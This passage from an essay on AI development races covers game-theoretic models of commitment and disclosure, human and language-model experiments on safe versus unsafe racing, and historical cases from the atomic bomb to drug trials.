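Fearon describes a further version in which whoever strikes first has an advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first but only 0.4 if B does, so B wins with probability 0.6 if it strikes first. Each side will keep the peace only if it gets at least as much as it would expect from striking first, which is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Together these exceed the value of the prize. Repetition doesn't help if the victim of a first strike never gets another turn. Fearon doubts the problem is often this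 extreme, and thinks first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible bargains without eliminating it. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism lies behind all these cases.

How far the argument applies to AI depends on how much power the technology could shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes from Fearon's theory that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds AI far beyond human ability. Fearon is more sceptical, arguing in his chapter of the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House that such AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or defend perfectly against them, so even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders may still attack first if they wrongly expect a rival to gain such a military advantage.

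### Tying one side's restraint to the other's

A developer can make its promise more credible by putting something valuable out of its own reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each developer leaves a deposit F with a third party and forfeits it if inspectors prove a breach, which they do with probability q. Rushing while the rival takes care is then worth 5 − qF. If q is 0.5, a deposit of 4 lowers this to 3, the same as joint care. Against a rival that rushes, rushing is worth −1 and care 0. Any larger deposit makes care the better choice whatever the rival does, but only if a developer that wins the race can't take its deposit back.

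Developers can also exchange sensitive information in parts. Suppose each disclosure lowers the discloser's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 3. In a single exchange, each developer does better by 1 if it withholds, so neither discloses. If they instead spread the exchange over many rounds and stop once either withholds, continued disclosure yields each of them 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. Withholding yields 3 once. Both therefore keep disclosing if δ is at least one third, provided they don't know which round is the last. If they knew, they would withhold in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

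In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) let each side make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do. In their main example, country 1 offers to divide some territory with country 2 without knowing whether country 2 is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a vulnerability that country 1 could then attack.

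Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 1 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. Either type would accept an offer of 0.6, which would leave country 1 with 0.4. Only the weak type would accept an offer of 0.2, but that offer gives country 1 an average of 0.62, so country 1 makes the low offer and a strong country 2 fights.

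A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and country 1 would then offer 0.6. But if an attack on the weak point would reduce country 2's payoff by another 0.3, country 2 would end up with 0.3, less than the 0.6 it would get from fighting. It therefore keeps the inspectors out and fights, although the war wastes 0.2.

With conditional disclosure, a strong country 2 reveals its strength only if country 1 has already committed to leave the weak point alone and offer, say, 0.7. Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it, including every outcome that wastes nothing.

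Each side may wait for the other to go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with computer programs that read and simulate each other. They build on a simpler program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise does whatever the rival program would do against it. That small chance stops the programs from simulating each other forever. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, it also lets a player exploit the other slightly by submitting a different program. At ε = 0.01, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the game's highest payoff.

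In practice, each side would have to prove that the program it showed was the one that controlled its behaviour, and reading the program might reveal the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They acknowledge that no current institution or AI system can make such commitments.

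Conditional disclosure would remove the conflict between transparency and security, because the two conflict only when the inspecting side cannot commit to not exploiting what it learns. It would solve Fearon's commitment problem only if the commitment still bound the stronger side after power had shifted. A developer that could replace the program enforcing its commitment after winning the race could break its promise.

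## Experiments with people and with language models

The models described so far assume that players calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested this by paying people to play the games. Most of the evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating corresponds to being careful and defecting to rushing. Experiments that stage an actual race are much rarer.

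### How often people cooperate

In a typical experiment, pairs of strangers play on computers, and a random draw after each round decides whether they continue. The chance of another round acts as the discount factor δ. When a game ends, each player starts a new one with another partner. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; journal version 2018) combines data from 15 studies, including some one-round games. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, all of whom saw their partner's moves without error.

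They compared games in which lasting cooperation is an equilibrium with games in which it is not. They also looked at whether cooperation is *risk-dominant*, meaning that the grim rule earns more than constant defection for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to follow either. The figures are the percentages of people who cooperated in the first round of a game:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
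|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Theory predicts failures of cooperation more accurately than successes. With experience, most people stop cooperating in games where theory predicts that cooperation cannot last, but about half still defect in games where it could.

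Much of the remaining variation depends on how much trust cooperation requires. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the grim rule earns 15 against itself at δ = 0.8 and 4 against a rival that always rushes. Constant rushing earns 9 against the grim rule and 5 against a rival that always rushes. A developer should therefore follow the grim rule if it thinks there is at least a 14 per cent chance that its rival will too. At δ = 0.55, the required chance rises to 69 per cent. Care is an equilibrium at both values of δ, but it is much more fragile at 0.55.

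Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate more when cooperating requires less trust in their partner. In two versions of the game they compared, δ was 0.875 and cooperation was risk-dominant. In the first, cooperation was worthwhile if the partner had at least a 5 per cent chance of following the grim rule, and by the seventh game 86 per cent of people cooperated in the first round. In the second, the threshold was 35 per cent, and only about a third cooperated. The versions differed mainly in the loss from cooperating alone, which was about ten times as large in the second, relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation. This fits Jervis's view that fear of being careful alone is the strongest force behind arms competition.

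People also respond more strongly to δ as they gain experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. A government or company may race for a decisive technology only once, so its leaders may behave more like beginners. People also tend to stop cooperating near the end of a game if they know when it will end, which is a bad sign for a race whose end the competitors can foresee.

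Two thirds of the choices come from studies that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, though they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

### When moves go wrong by accident

Real competitors can cause harm without meaning to. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied this with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's move with probability 1/8. Players were told when their own move had been reversed, but they saw only the resulting move from their partner, so they could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

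Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. With a benefit of 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium. Without the accidents, cooperation would have been an equilibrium even at that benefit, because it would have required a δ of only 2/3. People cooperated 32 per cent of the time in this treatment and 49 to 61 per cent of the time in the treatments with larger benefits.

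A low rate of accidents did not visibly reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time when there were no accidents and 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16. When it reversed one move in eight, cooperation fell to 59 per cent.

Players adapted to accidents by becoming slower to retaliate. After a partner's first defection, they cooperated in the next round 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without accidents. Few people used tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing, and so did the most successful strategies.

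Waiting for a second defection makes sense because it helps a player distinguish accidents from intent. Suppose 80 per cent of partners always mean to cooperate and the rest always mean to defect. If the computer reverses one move in eight, there is a 36 per cent chance that a defection in the first round was an accident. If the partner defects again in the second round, the chance that both were accidents is 8 per cent. In this experiment, a player who waited for the second defection risked losing about seven cents. With a dangerous technology, waiting another round could do far more harm.

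No strategy accounted for more than 30 per cent of the human players in any treatment, and many seemed to always defect, even where this earned them little. A developer that expects every rival to follow the equilibrium strategy will therefore often be wrong.

FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), who found a significant effect in the same direction. The original study does not show how people respond when they misread a rival's conduct, because the defections in it really happened, even if nobody intended them, and the player responsible always knew about the accident.

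### When players can see intentions

Rand and Fudenberg led another experiment in which accidents still happened but players could see what their partner had meant to do. People cooperated more than in similar games with hidden intentions, and about as much as in games without accidents. Most responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies based on fewer past rounds. When cooperation was very profitable, some also forgave a partner who had tried to defect but had cooperated by accident.

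This is direct evidence that people can cooperate more when they know more about each other. Players learned about a single past move, and they could trust the information because the computer supplied it. But a developer that wants to show a safety failure was an accident has to persuade its rival that its records are genuine, and those records may reveal secrets.

### A race between two companies

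In a race, players compete for a prize, one can take the lead, and the race may end before the loser can respond. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, cites an experiment by Zizzo (2002) in which people played a repeated patent race under uncertainty. Fernández Domingos and Han added a choice between safe and unsafe development, using a game based on the model by Han and colleagues.

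Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing one of two companies racing for "technological supremacy". An unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned it 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. Races ended at random after at least five rounds, with an expected length of nine.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A company that lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds and faced no setback.

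The table gives a company's average earnings if both companies stick to one choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, both companies do slightly better if both are unsafe. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is a trust dilemma.

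However, a company can easily exploit a rival that is always safe. If it makes one unsafe choice in a nine-round race, it wins by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so it can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A safe company must therefore be ready to respond to its rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and tit-for-tat with either a safe or an unsafe first move. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibria contain only strategies that start with an unsafe choice. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to play tit-for-tat with a safe start.

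If players readily copy whichever strategy earns most, the model predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels, according to *Humans Are More Diverse*. Participants actually chose the unsafe option 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time from the second round onwards. The model came closest to these results when Fernández Domingos and Han made copying depend only weakly on earnings and let players switch strategies at random more often.

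### Two failed predictions

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected participants to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a participant's willingness to take risks, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. The difference in how often participants chose safe development at the two risk levels was close to zero.

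The researchers added the treatment with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing that participants did not behave as the original model predicted. Unsafe choices were about eight percentage points more common in this treatment than in the other two. The researchers found a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison, but not after controlling for participants' characteristics.

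The three groups also differed in ways other than risk. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the treatments in different months. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the participants they analysed at the lowest risk, 23 per cent at the middle risk and 43 per cent at the highest. The eight-point difference is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to risk.

### Following a rival and falling behind

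Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Their most consistent finding was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a participant who had just chosen safe development would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development, the chance after a rival's unsafe choice would be about 65 per cent.

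The association was weaker (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression, which allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race. Part of the stronger result may therefore come from pairs that settled into unsafe play early, rather than from participants reacting to the last move.

The evidence about falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. If both companies had been safe in the previous round, a one-step lead lowered a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe development to about 43 per cent (p = 0.048). But if the participant had been unsafe and the rival safe, the coefficients imply that the same lead raised a 50 per cent chance to about 54 per cent. A simpler regression that did not separate these cases found no significant effect of race position.

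The rules also gave losing participants a reason to be unsafe that was unrelated to fear. A participant who was certain to lose earned 1.4 more points in every round by being unsafe and faced no setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a company could even earn more points by staying behind. Against a rival that was always unsafe, a company that made one safe choice and then only unsafe ones would finish half a step behind and keep about 16.6 points. If it was unsafe from the start, it would draw level but could expect only 6.8 points.

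Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations and do not claim that one move caused the next. A causal test could pair participants with a computer that made unsafe choices at random times.

### What the race did not test

Participants could see their rival's last move, total earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment did not test whether people race differently when they know less. Seeing a rival's conduct was not enough to prevent unsafe choices, which made up 58 per cent of all choices from the second round onwards. It lets players punish a rival for unsafe choices, but in this experiment they could do so only by making unsafe choices themselves.

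Each setback affected only the company that had it, so one company's haste could not destroy the other's earnings, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models it can. A laboratory version of those models could let a single setback wipe out both players' earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but they list both among the measures future experiments should test.

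None of these experiments compared racers who were told a rival's capability or safety record with racers who were not. Rand and Fudenberg's experiment varied what players knew about intentions, and Yoder and Haynes varied how much a careful first move revealed about a partner's type, but neither experiment included a race. Testing Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that disclosure makes evenly matched teams less careful would require a different design, in which the experimenter randomly assigns each player a capability and reveals it to the rival in only some of the races.

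### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, in the same race. The seven main models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

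Most of the models for which the researchers broke down the results also responded to risk differently from people:

| Percentage of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| People, from the second round | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
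| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 changed even more sharply, from almost always unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never unsafe at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano's figures look much like people's, but it seems to have reached them differently. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in how it responded to the rival's last move, although it was unsafe much less often.

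People also played in more varied ways. The researchers used a computer program to group the first five rounds of play by similar moves and positions, and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, but all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human data came from 340 individuals, while each model repeatedly played itself under the same instructions.

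The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither showed the steady increase one might expect from Han and colleagues' model. However, adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these races do not isolate the effect of more competition.

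It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. In one test, it never made an unsafe choice when the story was about technology, but it did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with the same rules.

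Instructions about risk affected the models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. People's choices between gambles had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). Among the models given a range of instructions, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's behavior in this race is therefore weak evidence of how people or companies would behave. If a company used such a model to make decisions in a real race, the wording of the model's instructions could largely determine how much risk the company took.

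## The historical record of weapons, science and drug races

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with the history of real technology races. They sort four cases by the gap between the competitors and whether it was public:

| | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide gap** | Missile gap: the United States rushed | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most states held back |
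| **Narrow gap** | South Africa: rivals did not respond to its secret bomb | Sputnik: the United States rushed |

They use a fifth case, the atomic bomb, to illustrate decisiveness. Because they chose the cases to illustrate their model, the fit does not test it. Their August 2023 draft also contains factual errors, and a different model often fits the history better.

### The atomic bomb

After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, refugee physicists feared that Hitler would build a bomb first. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German research stayed small. The Allies knew little about the German effort, and spending on their own programme, the Manhattan Project, reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944.

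Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Allies sped up as the race became more decisive. They write that estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when scientists still published their results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and funding rose sharply. But the 44 tons was the French physicist Francis Perrin's estimate for ordinary uranium oxide, so much of the range comes from comparing different materials. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which was reason enough to spend more. And publishing doesn't show that the scientists were careful, since a secret project can take just as many precautions.

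Secrecy also revealed the project to a Soviet physicist. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The physicist Edward Teller raised the project's best-known safety question in 1942, when he suggested that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Teller urged the government to delay and that he and other physicists stayed worried until after the first test, and they see the decision to go ahead as a choice of speed over safety. But Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical work, soon found that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and further calculations supported him. These checks took some of a few physicists' time but did not delay the engineers, so the episode is weak evidence of how much speed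 the project would have given up for safety.

The timing of the first test, in July 1945, illustrates the trade-off more clearly. Thunderstorms threatened to bring fallout down on nearby towns, but President Truman wanted a result for his conference with Stalin and Churchill, which opened the next day. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the test by only 90 minutes.

By then the German rival was gone. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team had found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in December 1944 because he thought it had lost its purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work went faster. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. (The draft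 has him writing this to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.)

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more care when it learns that it is far ahead. The Manhattan Project did not, probably because the bomb had also become valuable as a possible way to end the war with Japan and strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. News that a rival is weak can slow a project only if that rival is the main reason for the hurry.

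### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. After American spy satellites began photographing Soviet territory, an intelligence estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles, while the United States had about 40.

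Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the American build-up by saying that the United States believed it was weak. In their model, a state that knows only its own capability does take more risks when it is weak. But the Americans were wrong about Soviet capability, and players in the model never hold such false beliefs. When capabilities are public, a laggard in the model takes more care as the gap widens, so believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead should have made the United States more careful. The build-up is closer to George Downs and David Rocke's account of arms races, in which each state tries to match an arsenal that it overestimates.

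Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. The United States had just over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967, most of them deployed after the 1961 estimate. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country had built more than it needed because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would build next. Satellite photographs showed how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not what it planned to build. Historians also point to pressure from the Air Force and Congress, which better intelligence would not have removed.

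The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile first, but it had four missiles to the United States' 40, so it was not ahead, as the draft says its leaders knew. Nor were its engineers working slowly, as the draft also says. In October 1960 they were trying to launch a new missile before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and worked on it while it stood fully fuelled on the pad. An engine ignited and killed about a hundred people, including the commander of the missile forces. The Soviet Union was hiding that it was behind, and it cut corners as a weak state would in the private-capability model, although the accident harmed only people at the site.

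In October 1961 the American government announced that it was ahead. A year later, the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to narrow the gap cheaply. If the gap mattered most, he acted like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model that gambles because it expects to lose if it waits.

### Sputnik

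Before Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other was working on a satellite. President Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave speed a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American Vanguard project rushed to respond, and its rocket exploded on the launch pad in December. The first American satellite reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

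Emery-Xu and colleagues present the early space race as one between close rivals whose capabilities had become public. News of Sputnik clearly made the United States go faster, but it is less clear that the Americans took fewer precautions. The first successful American satellite came from an Army team that the government had been holding back, not from the Vanguard project, so part of the gain in speed came from letting a second team compete.

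In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a two-stage race, a firm quits when its rival finishes the first stage. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the United States sped up instead, because the satellite was a small part of what both sides wanted. They were also competing for prestige and for rockets that could carry nuclear warheads across the world.

The Soviet team had hurried too. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, feared that the Americans would be first, so he replaced a delayed, heavy scientific satellite with a simple metal sphere containing a radio transmitter. He saved time by making the satellite do less, an option missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a competitor can gain ground only by taking fewer precautions.

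### South Africa's secret bomb

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them by 1991 and admitted to them in 1993. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were. The draft calls the weapons thermonuclear, but they were simpler fission weapons of the kind dropped on Hiroshima.

The case is a poor test of that idea because there would probably have been no race even without secrecy. None of South Africa's neighbours was close to building a bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads.

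South Africa's nuclear programme was not completely secret either. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from several governments made South Africa cancel the test, but it still went on to build the weapons.

South Africa planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If it came under serious threat, it would tell Western governments privately, and if they did not help, it would reveal the weapons or test one. The plan resembles Baliga and Sjöström's model of strategic ambiguity, except that South Africa was trying to influence possible protectors as well as possible attackers.

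### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

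Former Soviet officials said they had assumed that the United States was cheating as well, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In Kydd's model, a costly signal of this kind can reassure a rival, but Soviet officials could not check that the Americans had no hidden programme.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to send inspectors. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected. The detection lag was about 16 years, counting from the programme's expansion in 1973.

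The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much closer checks in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could send inspectors to the other's declared sites at short notice and kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

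The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing fits the view that inspectors had deterred cheating, but Russia's relations with the West had also changed a great deal since 1987.

The two treaties also differ in how easy they are to check. Missiles are large, few factories make them, and under a total ban a single missile proves a breach. But a laboratory can grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines.

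Negotiators of both treaties faced the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1987 American negotiators dropped their own demand for inspections at any time and place after the Soviet side signalled that it might agree to them, partly because American agencies and companies did not want to be inspected. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, citing the risk to defence and commercial secrets.

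### Rushed protein structures

Each of these weapons races happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone if the rivals had known more. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have competed in thousands of smaller races under similar rules. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records dates and scores the quality of each structure.

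Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the database. Their quality index combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the structure fits data set aside for checking, and the number of implausible bond angles. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out growing the protein crystal, which can take the longest.

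Competition was harder to measure directly. Hill and Stein counted a race if two teams deposited almost identical proteins and the losing team made its deposit before the winner's structure became public. But scientists may hurry because they fear a rival, even if none exists. The main analysis therefore uses each protein's *potential*, the number of citations predicted from facts known in advance, such as its species and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 per cent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 per cent at the 10th percentile.

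Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months, or about 11 per cent, sooner than the low-potential ones. The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Controlling for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded *structural genomics* groups, whose task is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to care about being first.

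The genomics groups spent nearly two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary laboratories spent two and a half months less. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition speeds up the work by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Both estimates assume that difficulty rises with potential in the same way for both kinds of laboratory. They may be too low, because the genomics groups probably compete to some extent too.

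Another comparison used human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is valid only if the extra competition is the sole reason for the lower quality.

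In a simple comparison, Hill and Stein found almost no difference in quality between structures that were in a race and structures that were not. They attribute this to their imprecise measure of races. That is plausible, but it means the argument that competition harms quality depends on the indirect comparisons.

They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists answered questions about an imaginary project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly doing similar work planned to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely planned to take 17. The first group also planned 3.4 per cent fewer quality checks, a much smaller reduction than the roughly one-third cut in time. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed responded similarly. The answers are direct evidence of how news of a rival changes plans, though people may act differently on a real project.

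A prize for coming first can make people hurry even if it is not very large. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention.

A flawed structure resembles a safety failure because the team that rushes gets the credit while others bear much of the harm. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not sharp enough for designing drugs. But other scientists can repeat the work, and later versions recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair a global disaster this way. The scientists also had no disaster to fear, so they lacked the main reason for restraint in models of dangerous races.

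The teams could not see each other's progress, so the database can show how stronger competition affects rivals who work in secret, but not whether knowing how far along the others were would have made them more careful.

### News of a rival's failed drug

Drug companies learn about some of their rivals' results because firms usually announce when they abandon a drug. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing a drug against a particular disease. Phase II trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. He compared projects in the six months after a rival's failure with projects that had no such news but were the same age and for the same kind of disease.

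| Rival project that failed | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | no clear change |

A rival's failure leaves more of the market to the remaining firms, but it also warns them that drugs with the same mechanism may fail. For firms developing such drugs, the warning had the stronger effect. Most still carried on, since the failure only doubled the rate at which they abandoned projects, from an average of 1.2 per cent per quarter to about 2.5 per cent.

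Firms paid less attention to others' results when they had more evidence of their own. Firms with projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, showed no clear response when a rival's project failed in phase II. If developers of a dangerous technology behaved the same way, a warning from a less advanced rival might have little effect shortly before a release.

These estimates measure the effect of the news only if nothing else made similar projects fail at the same time. For example, two firms might each discover the same flaw in their own trials. Krieger found no increase in abandoned projects just before the announcements, and further checks suggested that independent failures did not explain the results.

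Sharing warnings may also encourage firms to try riskier ideas. Projects with more than five rivals using the same mechanism were about 24 per cent more likely to be abandoned in any given quarter. Krieger suggests that firms start weaker projects when they expect to learn early from others' results whether to stop. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model.

A firm that abandons a drug is responding to a warning, so the abandonment is not a safety failure. Dropping an unpromising drug also saves the firm money. The firm would have less reason to act on a warning about harm that fell mainly on other people.

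### Slower trials after compulsory disclosure

In 2017 a new rule in the United States required firms to report more of their trial results and to do so promptly. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, a working paper, compared drug development before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful phase II trials reported | 60% | 75% |
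| Successful phase II trials reported | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a phase II trial | about 700 days | about 900 days |
| Phase I trials followed by another trial within a year | nearly 70% | under 50% |

Firms disclosed more, especially about failures, and development slowed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that firms waited to learn from each other's trials instead of paying for their own.

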